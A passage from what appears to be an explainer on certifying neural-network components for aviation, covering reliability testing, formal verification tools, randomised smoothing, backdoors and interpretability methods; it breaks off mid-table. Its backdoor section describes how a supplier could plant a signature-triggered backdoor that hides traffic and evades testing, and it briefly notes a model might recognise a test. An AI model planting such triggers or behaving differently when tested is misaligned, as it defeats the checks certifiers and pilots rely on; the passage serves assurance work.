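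Developers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are unrelated, at least two fail together on only about 3 inputs in a trillion. But failures are often related. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than they would expect if the failures were unrelated. Some inputs are hard for every version, just as a distant glider in haze may be hard for every network. To show that shared failures are rare enough, the developer would have to test for them directly, which again takes too long.

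Very reliable software may still be possible. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year. But it is hard to prove such reliability before a system enters service. Developers of ordinary airborne software at level A rely on checks of the development process instead of a measured failure rate, but many of those checks don't work on a neural network.

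### Cars and the growth of field data

In a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a fatality to show at 95% confidence that they matched the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Smith (2018) quotes the passage in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, a message to a mailing list on system safety.

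Less serious harm is easier to measure because it is more common. RAND gives a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so by the same formula about 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough.

Field data can grow much faster once a product is in service. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, up from just over 220 million three months earlier (Waymo, 2026). Compared with human drivers in the same areas, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused any injury and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. The 95% reduction reflects about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

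These are the company's own calculations, but they use crash reports that it must file with the US road safety regulator, and outsiders can download the data. Peer-reviewed papers describe the method. Waymo reports that one of these papers, covering 56.7 million miles, found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

The comparison still has limits. Waymo adjusts for where its cars drive but not for the time of day, and it leaves out motorways. According to Quartz (2026), analysts point out that the cars use only roads mapped in advance. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, another mailing-list message, warns against comparing driving in low-risk conditions with averages that include high-risk ones. Waymo also pools results from many software versions, so the totals don't establish the crash rate of the latest one. Waymo does not yet report deaths separately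 because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result.

Crash data can't support a product's first release because the product has none yet. Waymo decides whether each new version is ready through a separate safety case, and uses crash data to check that process afterwards.

The traffic detector could also collect field data quickly. If 500 aeroplanes each flew 200 hours a year, they would have 10,000 encounters a year. But a pilot may never learn of an aircraft that the detector missed, whereas a car crash is hard to overlook. An encounter that draws no complaint can therefore count as a successful test only if someone checks a recording of it.

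### Counting evidence from before the test

The failure-free formula does not account for good data, careful training or earlier products. Bayesian inference can include such evidence. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible miss rate, and updates it with the test results. But few assessors could justify a complete prior, and when tests are few, the result depends heavily on the prior.

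Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor for less. The assessor might say only that there is a 90% chance that the traffic detector's network misses at most 1 encounter in 10,000. The method then uses the least favourable prior consistent with that statement. For a test without misses, this prior puts 90% of the probability at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 10% just above the limit of 1 in 1,000. After n encounters without a miss, the probability that the network meets its limit is:

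(0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ) / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

This reaches 95% after 830 encounters, compared with 2,995 for the ordinary test. The saving depends on the assessor's starting confidence:

| Starting confidence in at most 1 miss in 10,000 | Failure-free encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who starts at 95% confidence needs no test, so a reviewer should examine the starting figure as closely as the test. That figure could come from the developer's record. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded in all n earlier projects, and nothing else is known, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 90%. But to show that each of those eight networks missed at most 1 in 10,000 encounters, the developer would have needed about 30,000 failure-free encounters per network.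 Littlewood and Strigini add that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two software projects are.

Under this method, a single miss can also reduce confidence in the network to zero. The assessor's statement allows for a miss rate of zero, so the least favourable prior can put the whole 90% there. One miss rules out that rate, leaving only the 10% above the limit. To avoid this, the assessor has to justify a lowest plausible miss rate. If that rate is 1 in 100,000, a test with one miss needs about 5,400 encounters, more than the 4,740 in the ordinary test.

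Salako and Muhammad found that even a conservative analysis could make unreliable software look acceptable when the failure logs didn't separate false alarms from missed dangers. The traffic detector's log should therefore record misses and false alarms separately.

Correlated tests are also a problem here. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) adds a second unknown to the calculation, the probability that one failure follows another. The assessor can then see how much the claim depends on assuming that the tests are independent.

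Conservative Bayesian inference could reduce the testing needed for the level C traffic detector, but it can't make testing feasible for the autonomous version. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, a developer wants to claim a median time to failure of a million hours after only 1,000 hours of testing. The assessor must essentially believe the claim before the test starts. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) applies the conservative method to cars and also finds that extreme requirements need very strong prior evidence.

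### Errors a reviewer can spot

If a team trains 20 networks whose failure rates are all exactly at the limit and tests each on a fresh set of 2,995 encounters, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the team reports only the network that passed, the result looks like a single successful test. To keep the chance of a false pass to 5% across all 20 attempts, the team would need to test each network on 5,989 encounters and require no misses. Alternatively, it could choose one network first and test only that one on new encounters. A reviewer can check the number of attempts in the log of test-set use.

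**An average can hide a weak spot.** If 1% of encounters involve gliders, a test of 2,995 encounters includes about 30. A network that misses 1 glider in 20 has a 21% chance of detecting all 30. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. For this reason, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a separate estimate for each set of conditions.

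Showing a miss rate separately for each condition takes far more tests. The team needs 2,995 glider encounters to show a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 for gliders alone. It needs at least 47,920 encounters to show that rate for each of the 240 pairs of operating conditions, even though each encounter covers 15 pairs. The safety team has to decide which conditions are dangerous enough to need their own limit, and accept weaker evidence for the rest.

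Littlewood and Strigini stress that a failure rate applies to a product in a particular setting, so a rate measured under the wrong mix of conditions can mislead. The traffic detector's network meets its limit when the sun is behind the other aircraft in 4% of encounters. For an owner who flies home westwards every afternoon, that share might be 10%, and the network would then miss 21 in 10,000, twice the limit. The formulas also assume that a component behaves the same way in tests as in service, which may not be true of a general-purpose model that can recognise a test.

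A reviewer can catch a mismatch by comparing the times, routes and aircraft types in the test log with records of how customers fly. If the developer chose the test days for good weather, the log will show few hazy afternoons.

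## Proving properties of a neural network mathematically

EASA lists ensuring the absence of unintended behaviour among the main challenges of machine learning. Testing alone can't establish that absence, because even a long test leaves some inputs untried. A mathematical proof can show that the network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a stated region. For the traffic detector, the region might be every picture that differs from a particular photograph by at most one brightness step per pixel. If the proof holds, no camera noise of that size can remove the aircraft's mark from that photograph.

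### A proof small enough to do by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

The aim is to prove that y never exceeds 1. Interval arithmetic computes a lower and an upper bound on the value at each step. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of h₂, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose, because h₁ reaches 1 only when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and h₂ reaches 1 only when those values are swapped.

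Splitting the problem into two cases gives the exact answer. If x₁ is at least x₂, then h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. Otherwise h₁ = 0 and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the proof is complete.

Branch-and-bound programs apply the same idea to larger networks:

1. Calculate a bound on the output over the whole region.
2. If the bound is within the limit, stop, because the property holds.
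3. If not, look for an actual input that breaks the limit. Such a counterexample shows that the property is false.
4. If none turns up, split the region into smaller ones, or split a unit into its "on" case (positive output) and its "off" case (zero). Then repeat the steps for each part.

Each split can double the work. A network with n units has up to 2ⁿ on/off combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

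Better bounds reduce the number of splits. When d = x₁ − x₂ is between −1 and 1, h₁ is never above the straight line (d + 1)/2, and h₂ is never above the straight line (1 − d)/2. Adding the two lines cancels d, which proves that y is at most 1 without any splitting. Most leading programs now combine straight-line bounds like these with branch-and-bound.

### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. It uses the distance, direction, heading and speeds of two aircraft to choose between "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. An early design stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft computers. Engineers therefore tried replacing the table with 45 neural networks of 300 units each, which took up less than three megabytes in total.

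In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues set out to prove properties of neural networks when dedicated tools could handle only 10 to 20 units in a single layer. They also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

The program Reluplex first solves the network's linear equations while allowing units to violate the rule that a negative sum becomes zero. It then repairs those units one by one, and splits a unit into on and off cases only after repairing it five times. Often, once it had split about 10% of the units, the resulting tighter bounds determined whether each of the others was on or off.

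Reluplex ran 171 checks, covering ten properties on varying numbers of networks. It proved that the property held in 130 checks, found a counterexample in 36 and ran out of time in 5. For example, it proved that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in specified situations with another aircraft directly ahead.

Of the 36 counterexamples, 35 violated the requirement that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is distant and slow. The networks violated it because they are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice. The researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable, so the fault lay in the requirement. The last counterexample confirmed a disagreement with the original table that had also appeared in simulations, and the plan was to fix it by retraining.

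Larger input regions took much longer to verify. At one test point, Reluplex needed 6 seconds to prove that input changes of up to 0.01 would not alter the advice. Proving the same for changes of up to 0.1 took 4 hours.

### What the tools can do in 2026

Researchers compare such tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Three of the tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions within the limit of 116 seconds per question, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, took about two seconds on many of them.

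The main part of the competition had 3,373 questions about networks with between about 100 and 138 million parameters. The winner settled 3,164, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It settled every question about very small text classifiers, which made up nearly a third of the total, and 91% of the rest.

The overall percentage says little about any one kind of network, as the winner's results on six sets of questions show:

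| Network | Input values that may vary | Average time limit | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Camera-based controller for a taxiing aircraft | 4 | 15 minutes | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Small object detector | 8,112 | 5 minutes | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 2,700 to 12,000 | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 1 to 150,528 | 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0 |
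| Collins Aerospace network | 1.2 million | 1 hour | 0 | 6 | 0 |

VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, yet the winner proved every property, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a proof is. The size of the input region matters too, and some of the VGG-16 properties allowed only a few pixels to change.

The traffic sign networks did well on ordinary tests, where the best recognised 96% of German signs. But no tool proved any of the 45 properties, and the winning tool found a harmful change in 36 cases.

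The small object detector is the most similar to the invented traffic detector. Each property requires at least one of its boxes to keep finding the right object, with a score above a set threshold, under any small change to the picture. Its designers made it easier to verify by replacing most of an existing detector with a much smaller network, which they trained on pictures altered to fool it. It takes pictures of 52 by 52 pixels, while the traffic detector's camera produces pictures with about 370 times as many pixels.

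Training a network so that its properties are easier to prove can also make it less accurate. One set of verification problems used networks that sort small photographs into ten classes and were trained to resist changes to the pixels. A network trained for changes of up to 2 brightness steps per pixel was right on 84% of ordinary photographs and provably right on 66%. A similar network trained for changes of up to 8 steps was right on 57% and provably right on 35%. A traffic detector that is easy to verify but misses far more aircraft would be a poor choice.

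The developer should count proofs, counterexamples and timeouts separately. Suppose a verification tool checks 1,000 pictures and returns 850 proofs, 90 counterexamples and 60 timeouts. It has reached an answer for 94% of the pictures, but has proved the network stable on only 85%.

Verification tools can give wrong results. The competition counted 1 incorrect result for the winner and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. These counts include missing counterexamples. On a set of 200 questions about vision transformers, a type of image network, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200, while the winner reported 123. No tool produced a counterexample, so ACT received full marks, although it had 10 incorrect results elsewhere.

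The organisers' long-term goal is for every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. This would be especially useful to a certifier, who could then examine a simple checker instead of a complicated search program. It would also matter less who or what wrote the search program. An AI coding assistant did most of the work on Vibecheck, the tool that came second, over two months. Vibecheck had no incorrect results in the main track, but those test results don't prove that the program is correct.

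### Randomised smoothing

Branch-and-bound needs the network's weights and can run out of time on a large network, whereas randomised smoothing needs only the network's answers. The developer makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common answer. The product must use this vote instead of the network's single answer. A small change to the picture barely alters the mix of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a large majority.

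Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), proved how large a change the vote can withstand:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and p is a lower bound, above one half, on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning answer. A normally distributed quantity has probability p of falling below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its average. For p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326, so with σ = 0.25 the radius R is about 0.58.

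The size of a change, which is compared with R, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a single pixel could change by 0.58 if no others changed. If all the traffic detector's million pixels change equally, each may change by only 0.58/1,000 = 0.00058, about a seventh of one brightness step. Changing every pixel by 0.004, which was enough to fool the simple weighted sum in the first section, has a size of 4, about seven times R.

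The formula is exact, but the certificate is statistical because testers cannot calculate p exactly for a large network and must estimate it from a sample. If the network classifies all 299 noisy copies in a sample as "aircraft", the formula for failure-free tests shows that p is at least 0.99 at 95% confidence. The radius grows slowly as copies are added. Doubling it to 1.16 requires p to be above 0.999998, which takes about 1.8 million copies, all classified as "aircraft".

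A stable answer can also be wrong. Noise of 0.25, a quarter of the full brightness range, could easily hide an aircraft five pixels wide, and the vote would then be a very stable "no aircraft".

Some verification tools offer another statistical method, conformal prediction, which calibrates its bounds on sample data. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes one such tool. Its developers say the method scales better to large networks and inputs but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

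### What to prove about a picture

Researchers could write the requirements for ACAS Xu as formulas because its inputs were distances, angles and speeds. No such formula exists for "an aircraft is in this image", because nobody can define an aircraft in terms of pixel values.

The usual way around this is to take a picture that a person has labelled and prove that small changes to it don't alter the network's answer. The proof doesn't cover new pictures outside the range of those changes, and that range is usually tiny. In the competition's MetaRoom questions, a camera moves or turns slightly while a network identifies objects in a room. The winner proved 93 of 100 properties, but the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre.

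Vibration of an aeroplane's camera can change the image far more than a proof allows for. Suppose the team proves that the traffic detector's mark survives any change of up to 0.004 per pixel. If vibration shifts the picture sideways by one pixel, the brightness at the edge of the other aircraft might change by 0.3, which is 75 times the limit, so the proof may not cover even the next frame of the same video.

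For the taxiing aircraft in the table, researchers covered larger changes by joining the controller to a second network that generates images of the taxiway. The combined network takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings, so a single proof can cover a range of positions. In the competition, the tools checked whether the controller's output stayed close to that of a simpler model of it, and the winner proved this in 59 of 60 cases. But the proofs hold only for images the second network can generate, so if it never generates a wet taxiway, they don't cover wet taxiways.

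Proof works better where the inputs have a plain meaning. Collins Aerospace supplied networks that use sensor readings to estimate how long an aircraft part will last. Engineers can require such an estimate to stay within a given range for certain readings, or to move in only one direction as readings worsen. Seven tools settled all 62 questions about such requirements, proving that 45 held and finding counterexamples to the other 17.

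Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue that a proven property of a model is useful in practice only when engineers connect it to the requirements of the whole system. They recommend concentrating proofs on parts whose correct behaviour people can specify. In the traffic detector, those parts include the software that turns marks into tones. The team could prove that every mark above the score threshold leads to a tone within half a second unless the pilot has muted it. Evidence that the network marks the aircraft would still come mostly from testing, supplemented by proofs about small disturbances.

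### Rounding errors

The hand proof used exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Suppose a computer keeps four significant digits. It rounds 1,000 + 0.4 to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 1,000 + 0.8 rounds to 1,001. Real computers keep more digits, but a large network adds millions of numbers, and different machines may add them in different orders and get different results.

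Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic in Reluplex because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. The program measured the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and corrected it when it grew too large. They acknowledge that these checks do not guarantee a correct result.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Jia and Rinard started with pictures for which a verification tool had certified a network as robust. They found altered versions within the supposedly safe region that changed the network's answer.

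In earlier years, the competition's organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another "disproved" it, and both could count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must be inside the allowed region, with no tolerance, and the organisers recalculate the output with one fixed version of the software. If the output counts as a violation only with a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases may still depend on how a computer runs the network.

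The practical remedy is to prove a stronger property than the product needs. If the traffic detector's score on the flight computer can differ from the calculated one by up to 0.01, the team should prove that the calculated score stays above 0.51, so that the score on the flight computer stays above the 0.5 needed for a mark. The team also has to justify the figure of 0.01, because the largest difference seen in tests may not be the largest possible.

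VNN-LIB 2.0, a new version of the competition's specification language, may help because it can express properties that involve more than one network. The team could use it to state that the outputs of the original and converted networks never differ by more than 0.01 in a given input region, then try to prove it.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Noise and rounding are accidental, but a supplier may also deceive its customer by planting a backdoor in a network, which is hidden behaviour that the supplier can later set off with a secret change to the input, called a trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a supplier can plant backdoors that no practical test will find. The proofs rely on standard cryptographic assumptions that certain calculations would take any computer far too long. Nobody has proved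 these assumptions, but much of internet security depends on similar ones.

Their first result shows how to hide a backdoor in any model from a "black-box" tester, who can run the network but not look inside it. The method uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Suppose a dishonest supplier adds a signature check to the traffic detector. If the faintest brightness differences in certain pixels encode a valid signature for the rest of the picture, the detector reports no traffic. Otherwise it behaves exactly as before. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to notice anything, so even a million test encounters wouldn't reveal the backdoor.

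An engineer who could read the program might notice the signature check. The second result applies to "white-box" reviewers, who have the network's design, its weights and the training data. It covers particular training methods that choose some of the network's numbers at random and train only the rest. A dishonest trainer chooses the "random" numbers so that they contain a secret pattern. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, reviewers can't tell these numbers from honestly chosen ones in any practical amount of time. The trainer can use exactly the data and training program that the customer prescribed and tamper only with the randomness.

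A certifier therefore cannot treat a failed search for backdoors as proof that there are none, even with full access to the network. But the results don't show that backdoors are common. The white-box result also doesn't cover every kind of training, and it doesn't directly apply to the traffic detector, whose developer trains all the layers. A sound proof about a region rules out any trigger inside that region, but not elsewhere.

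The certifier can still control how the network is trained, and should have someone independent of the supplier generate new random starting numbers and retrain the network from them. Repeating the training from the supplier's own starting numbers may reproduce the backdoor.

It is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without finding it, as Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025). In the simplest case, the correct answer f(x) is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the suspect network is right on nearly all random inputs. The user never gives it x itself. Instead, the user picks a random input r, runs the network on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second answer from the first:

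f(x + r) − f(r) = f(x)

If r varies widely enough, both inputs look random, so a trigger hidden in x never reaches the network intact. Repeating this with other values of r guards against occasional wrong answers.

The method needs no access to the weights, but the user must know something about the mathematical form of the correct answers. The paper extends the method to some more complicated functions, such as polynomials. Nobody knows of a suitable form for recognising aircraft, and adding a random picture to the camera's view would hide the aircraft in noise, so the developer of the traffic detector would still have to rely on controlling the training.

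## Judging whether the component can be understood well enough

Tests and proofs describe what the traffic detector's network does, but not why. Suppose the network responds to condensation trails, and nearly every aircraft in the test left one. The network could pass all 2,995 encounters and then miss an aircraft that leaves no trail in dry air. Someone who understood the network could catch this fault before anyone installed it.

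The interpretability gate requires claims that a test can disprove, so the developer must first decide who needs to understand what, then choose methods and tests to match.

### Who needs to understand what

EASA uses the word "explainability" for both interpretability and explanations, but splits it by audience. Development and post-operational explainability serves engineers, certifiers and accident investigators, who want details of the model's inner workings. Operational explainability serves the people who use the system. Issue 02 has 19 objectives for the two kinds:

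| Objectives | What the applicant must do | For the traffic detector |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-01 and 02 | List the people other than users who need to understand the system, and what they need | Developers, the authority, accident investigators |
| EXP-03 | Choose and document methods that meet those needs | Tests with edited pictures |
| EXP-04 | Give a level of confidence for the output | A score for each mark |
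| EXP-05 to 08 | Monitor inputs, outputs and confidence, and record the results | Comparison of haze and brightness with the operating limits |
| EXP-09 | Record what people need to explain the behaviour later | Pictures, marks, tones and use of the mute switch |
| EXP-10 to 16 | Decide which outputs need an explanation for the user, and make it clear, relevant, timely and suitably detailed | The box around the other aircraft |
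| EXP-17 | Ensure that the explanation is valid | A box that shows what triggered the mark |
| EXP-18 and 19 | Train users to respond to the monitors, and tell them about unsafe conditions | The notice near the sun |

A developer looking for faults needs to know which features of the picture affect the output. EASA expects the methods to help, at a minimum, to strengthen the link between input and output, detect remaining bias and show the absence of unintended behaviour.

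The pilot has 15 seconds to find the other aircraft, decide and turn. EASA notes that a real-time explanation has no benefit in a time-critical situation. Training can provide some of the explanation beforehand, for example by teaching pilots that the detector is weak near the sun. EASA gives an improved display of visual traffic as an example of a Level 1A system, and for this level it asks for no special explanations beyond what existing cockpit design rules require. The box is therefore largely the developer's choice, but a misleading box can still make the pilot look in the wrong place.

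An investigator needs recordings to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs before an accident. For aircraft, EASA wants these recordings stored in crash-resistant memory that keeps its data for long periods without power, and it wants tools for reading them. If only the tones were recorded, an investigator could tell that the detector was silent, but not whether the network missed the aircraft or the loudspeaker failed.

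The objectives come with little guidance on how to meet them. EASA suggests no means of compliance for EXP-17, the objective on validity, and calls its list of methods for EXP-03 illustrative. Car makers have a similar problem. Priyadershi (2026), in *Output Type Before Quality*, extracted the requirements for explanations from four safety publications for automated driving and found that standards describe required outcomes without prescribing methods. Turning these requirements into testable criteria takes judgement.

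One of the four, ISO/PAS 8800, treats explainability as a safety-related property and lists counterfactual analysis among its analysis techniques. Counterfactual analysis works out what would have happened if something had been different. A coloured map of important pixels doesn't show that, however sharp it is. A panel should check whether an explanation is the right kind of evidence for the claim before judging how good the explanation is.

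### Models simple enough to read

The most direct way to understand a model is to use one that people can read, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). Her main argument is that a separate explanation of a complicated model must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. If the explanations match the model 90% of the time, a user can't tell which ones are wrong.

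Rudin also disputes that readable models are less accurate. One of her example models uses three rules about age, sex and earlier offences to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial product whose formula is secret.

A readable model needs no separate test of faithfulness, because the rules people read are the rules the computer runs. The team should still check that people can follow those rules. It can give reviewers 50 new inputs, ask them to work out each output by hand, and then count the errors. A decision tree with 100,000 branches would fail this test even though each branch is a simple rule.

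Rudin's case is strongest where each input already has a meaning, such as age or airspeed. A single pixel has no such meaning, so no short list of rules about pixels will recognise a glider in haze. For pictures, her group builds networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of stored examples. This makes some of the reasoning visible, but a person still has to trust the network's measure of similarity.

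In aviation too, EASA reports that high safety standards are pushing some applicants back towards AI based on explicit knowledge, which people can read. The traffic detector's team could keep the network for finding aircraft and use written rules to decide when to sound the tone.

### Attribution maps

An attribution map gives each pixel a number for how much it contributed to the model's output, and usually shows the numbers as colours. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as a pixel changes slightly. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real image. SHAP compares the output with the model's output on typical data and divides the difference among the features.

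Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues devised a basic test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and redrew the saliency maps. A map that depends on what the network learned should change. Maps from plain gradients passed, but those from guided backpropagation hardly changed. Those maps looked convincing because they traced the edges of objects in the picture, which any edge detector can do.

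A map can pass this test and still mislead. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied "complete" methods, whose attributions add up to the difference between the model's score and its average score on the baseline. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are both complete.

With only one feature, the attribution must equal that difference. Let the feature be the brightness of a trail, with 0 as the baseline and 0.5 as the actual value. Four networks could behave as follows:

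| Network | Score at 0 | Score at 0.5 | Attribution | Effect of a slightly brighter trail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | None: the score levels off at 0.4 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | Raises the score |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | Lowers the score, which peaked at 1.5 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | None: the score is always 1 |

A, B and C have the same attribution but respond differently to the trail. A and D have different attributions but behave identically near 0.5. The attribution includes behavior at the baseline, far from 0.5, so it can't show what a small change near 0.5 would do.

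The general theorem adds a second condition, linearity, which concerns models that are simple sums of separate functions of each feature. It then considers a reviewer who uses only the attribution to decide whether a network has some behaviour near a given input. Sensitivity is the chance of flagging a network that has the behaviour, and specificity is the chance of clearing one that doesn't. For the worst-case networks:

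sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss also gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The theorem assumes a type of model flexible enough to include awkward cases like those in the table, as ordinary neural networks are. It does not apply to purely linear models, for which most attribution methods work.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight standard datasets, since normally trained networks might not be as bad as the worst case. For each dataset, they trained ten networks with different random seeds and picked 20 examples. They changed one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range, recorded how the output changed, and checked whether the attribution would have predicted that change. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. Gradients and two other local methods could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was comparable to guessing.

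The image experiments treated single pixels as features, whereas a reviewer of the traffic detector would ask about a whole trail. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the experiments don't show how often attributions for groups fail in practice. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports another impossibility result, for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also reports a positive result for attributions that score whole groups.

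Some effects have to be assigned to a group of features. Suppose a network detects an aircraft only when both wings are visible. Removing either wing, or both, lowers its score by 1. Assigning each wing an effect of 1 gives a total of 2, twice the real effect of removing both, while assigning each wing half understates the effect of removing just one. The correct description assigns a single effect of 1 to the pair.

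Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of stating the question precisely and running the model many times. The traffic detector's team can erase the aircraft from a picture and leave the trail, after which the mark should vanish, or erase the trail and leave the aircraft, after which the mark should stay. If the network responds correctly on each of 299 independently chosen pictures, the failure-free formula gives an upper bound of 1% on the rate of wrong responses, at 95% confidence.

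The network may react to a smudge left by the editing, so the team should also edit an equally large patch of empty sky and confirm that the output does not change. It can test the box on the pilot's display in the same way, by checking that the mark disappears when the area inside the box is covered but not when an area of the same size elsewhere is covered.

### Concepts and examples

Explanations based on pixels are hard for people to interpret, so some methods use concepts instead. In testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), an engineer collects pictures with and without trails. A program finds the direction in the network's internal values that best separates the two sets. It then measures the share of aircraft pictures for which a small step in that direction raises the "aircraft" score. A share of 90% suggests that trails affect the score, while a share near the level for randomly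 chosen concepts suggests that they don't.

A concept bottleneck model first estimates named concepts, such as "wing" and "tail", and then calculates its answer from those estimates. An engineer can change an estimate and see whether the answer changes as it should. The estimates may still carry hidden information that makes their names misleading. For example, the "wing" value might also rise when there is a trail.

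Example-based methods identify relevant training pictures instead. Influence functions, for instance, estimate which pictures most affected a particular output. If the network marks a cloud as an aircraft and the top-ranked pictures all show clouds labelled as aircraft, the developer has found a labelling fault. The developer can test directly whether those pictures caused the error by removing them, retraining the network and checking whether the error disappears.

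TCAV requires someone to think of trails first. Influence functions don't, but a person has to notice what the top-ranked pictures have in common.

### Looking for a fault that nobody has named

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether attribution maps, TCAV and influence functions can find a fault the user doesn't already suspect. They used photographs of dogs and X-rays of hands and knees. They planted a cue with no medical meaning, such as a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, in one class of training pictures, such as hands of children before puberty.

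They then checked that each network had the fault by adding the cue to pictures the network had put in other classes and counting how many it now put in the cue's class. They classed a network as faulty if more than 85% of the pictures switched, and as clean if fewer than 10% did for every cue and class.

The table shows their results for attribution maps of hand X-rays with the tag. A similarity score of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and above 0.75 is high.

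| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network's map of a tagged picture, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Clean network's map of a tagged picture, against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and clean networks' maps of pictures without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

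The maps highlight the tag when the network relies on it, and almost as strongly when the network ignores it. Guided backpropagation scored best at finding the tag and worst on false alarms, which fits its failure in the 2018 test. All the attribution methods performed poorly on the blurred background.

The test in the last row simulates an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at ordinary pictures. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not reveal the fault. For three of the methods, the two networks' maps were only weakly similar, but an engineer could not use that difference because real projects have no fault-free copy of the network for comparison.

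TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, and it raised fewer false alarms. It detected reliance on the blur poorly, even when they tested for it. When they looked only at ordinary medical concepts, they could not tell the faulty networks from the clean ones.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The medians for the faulty classifier were:

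| What participants saw | Not warned about possible cues | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
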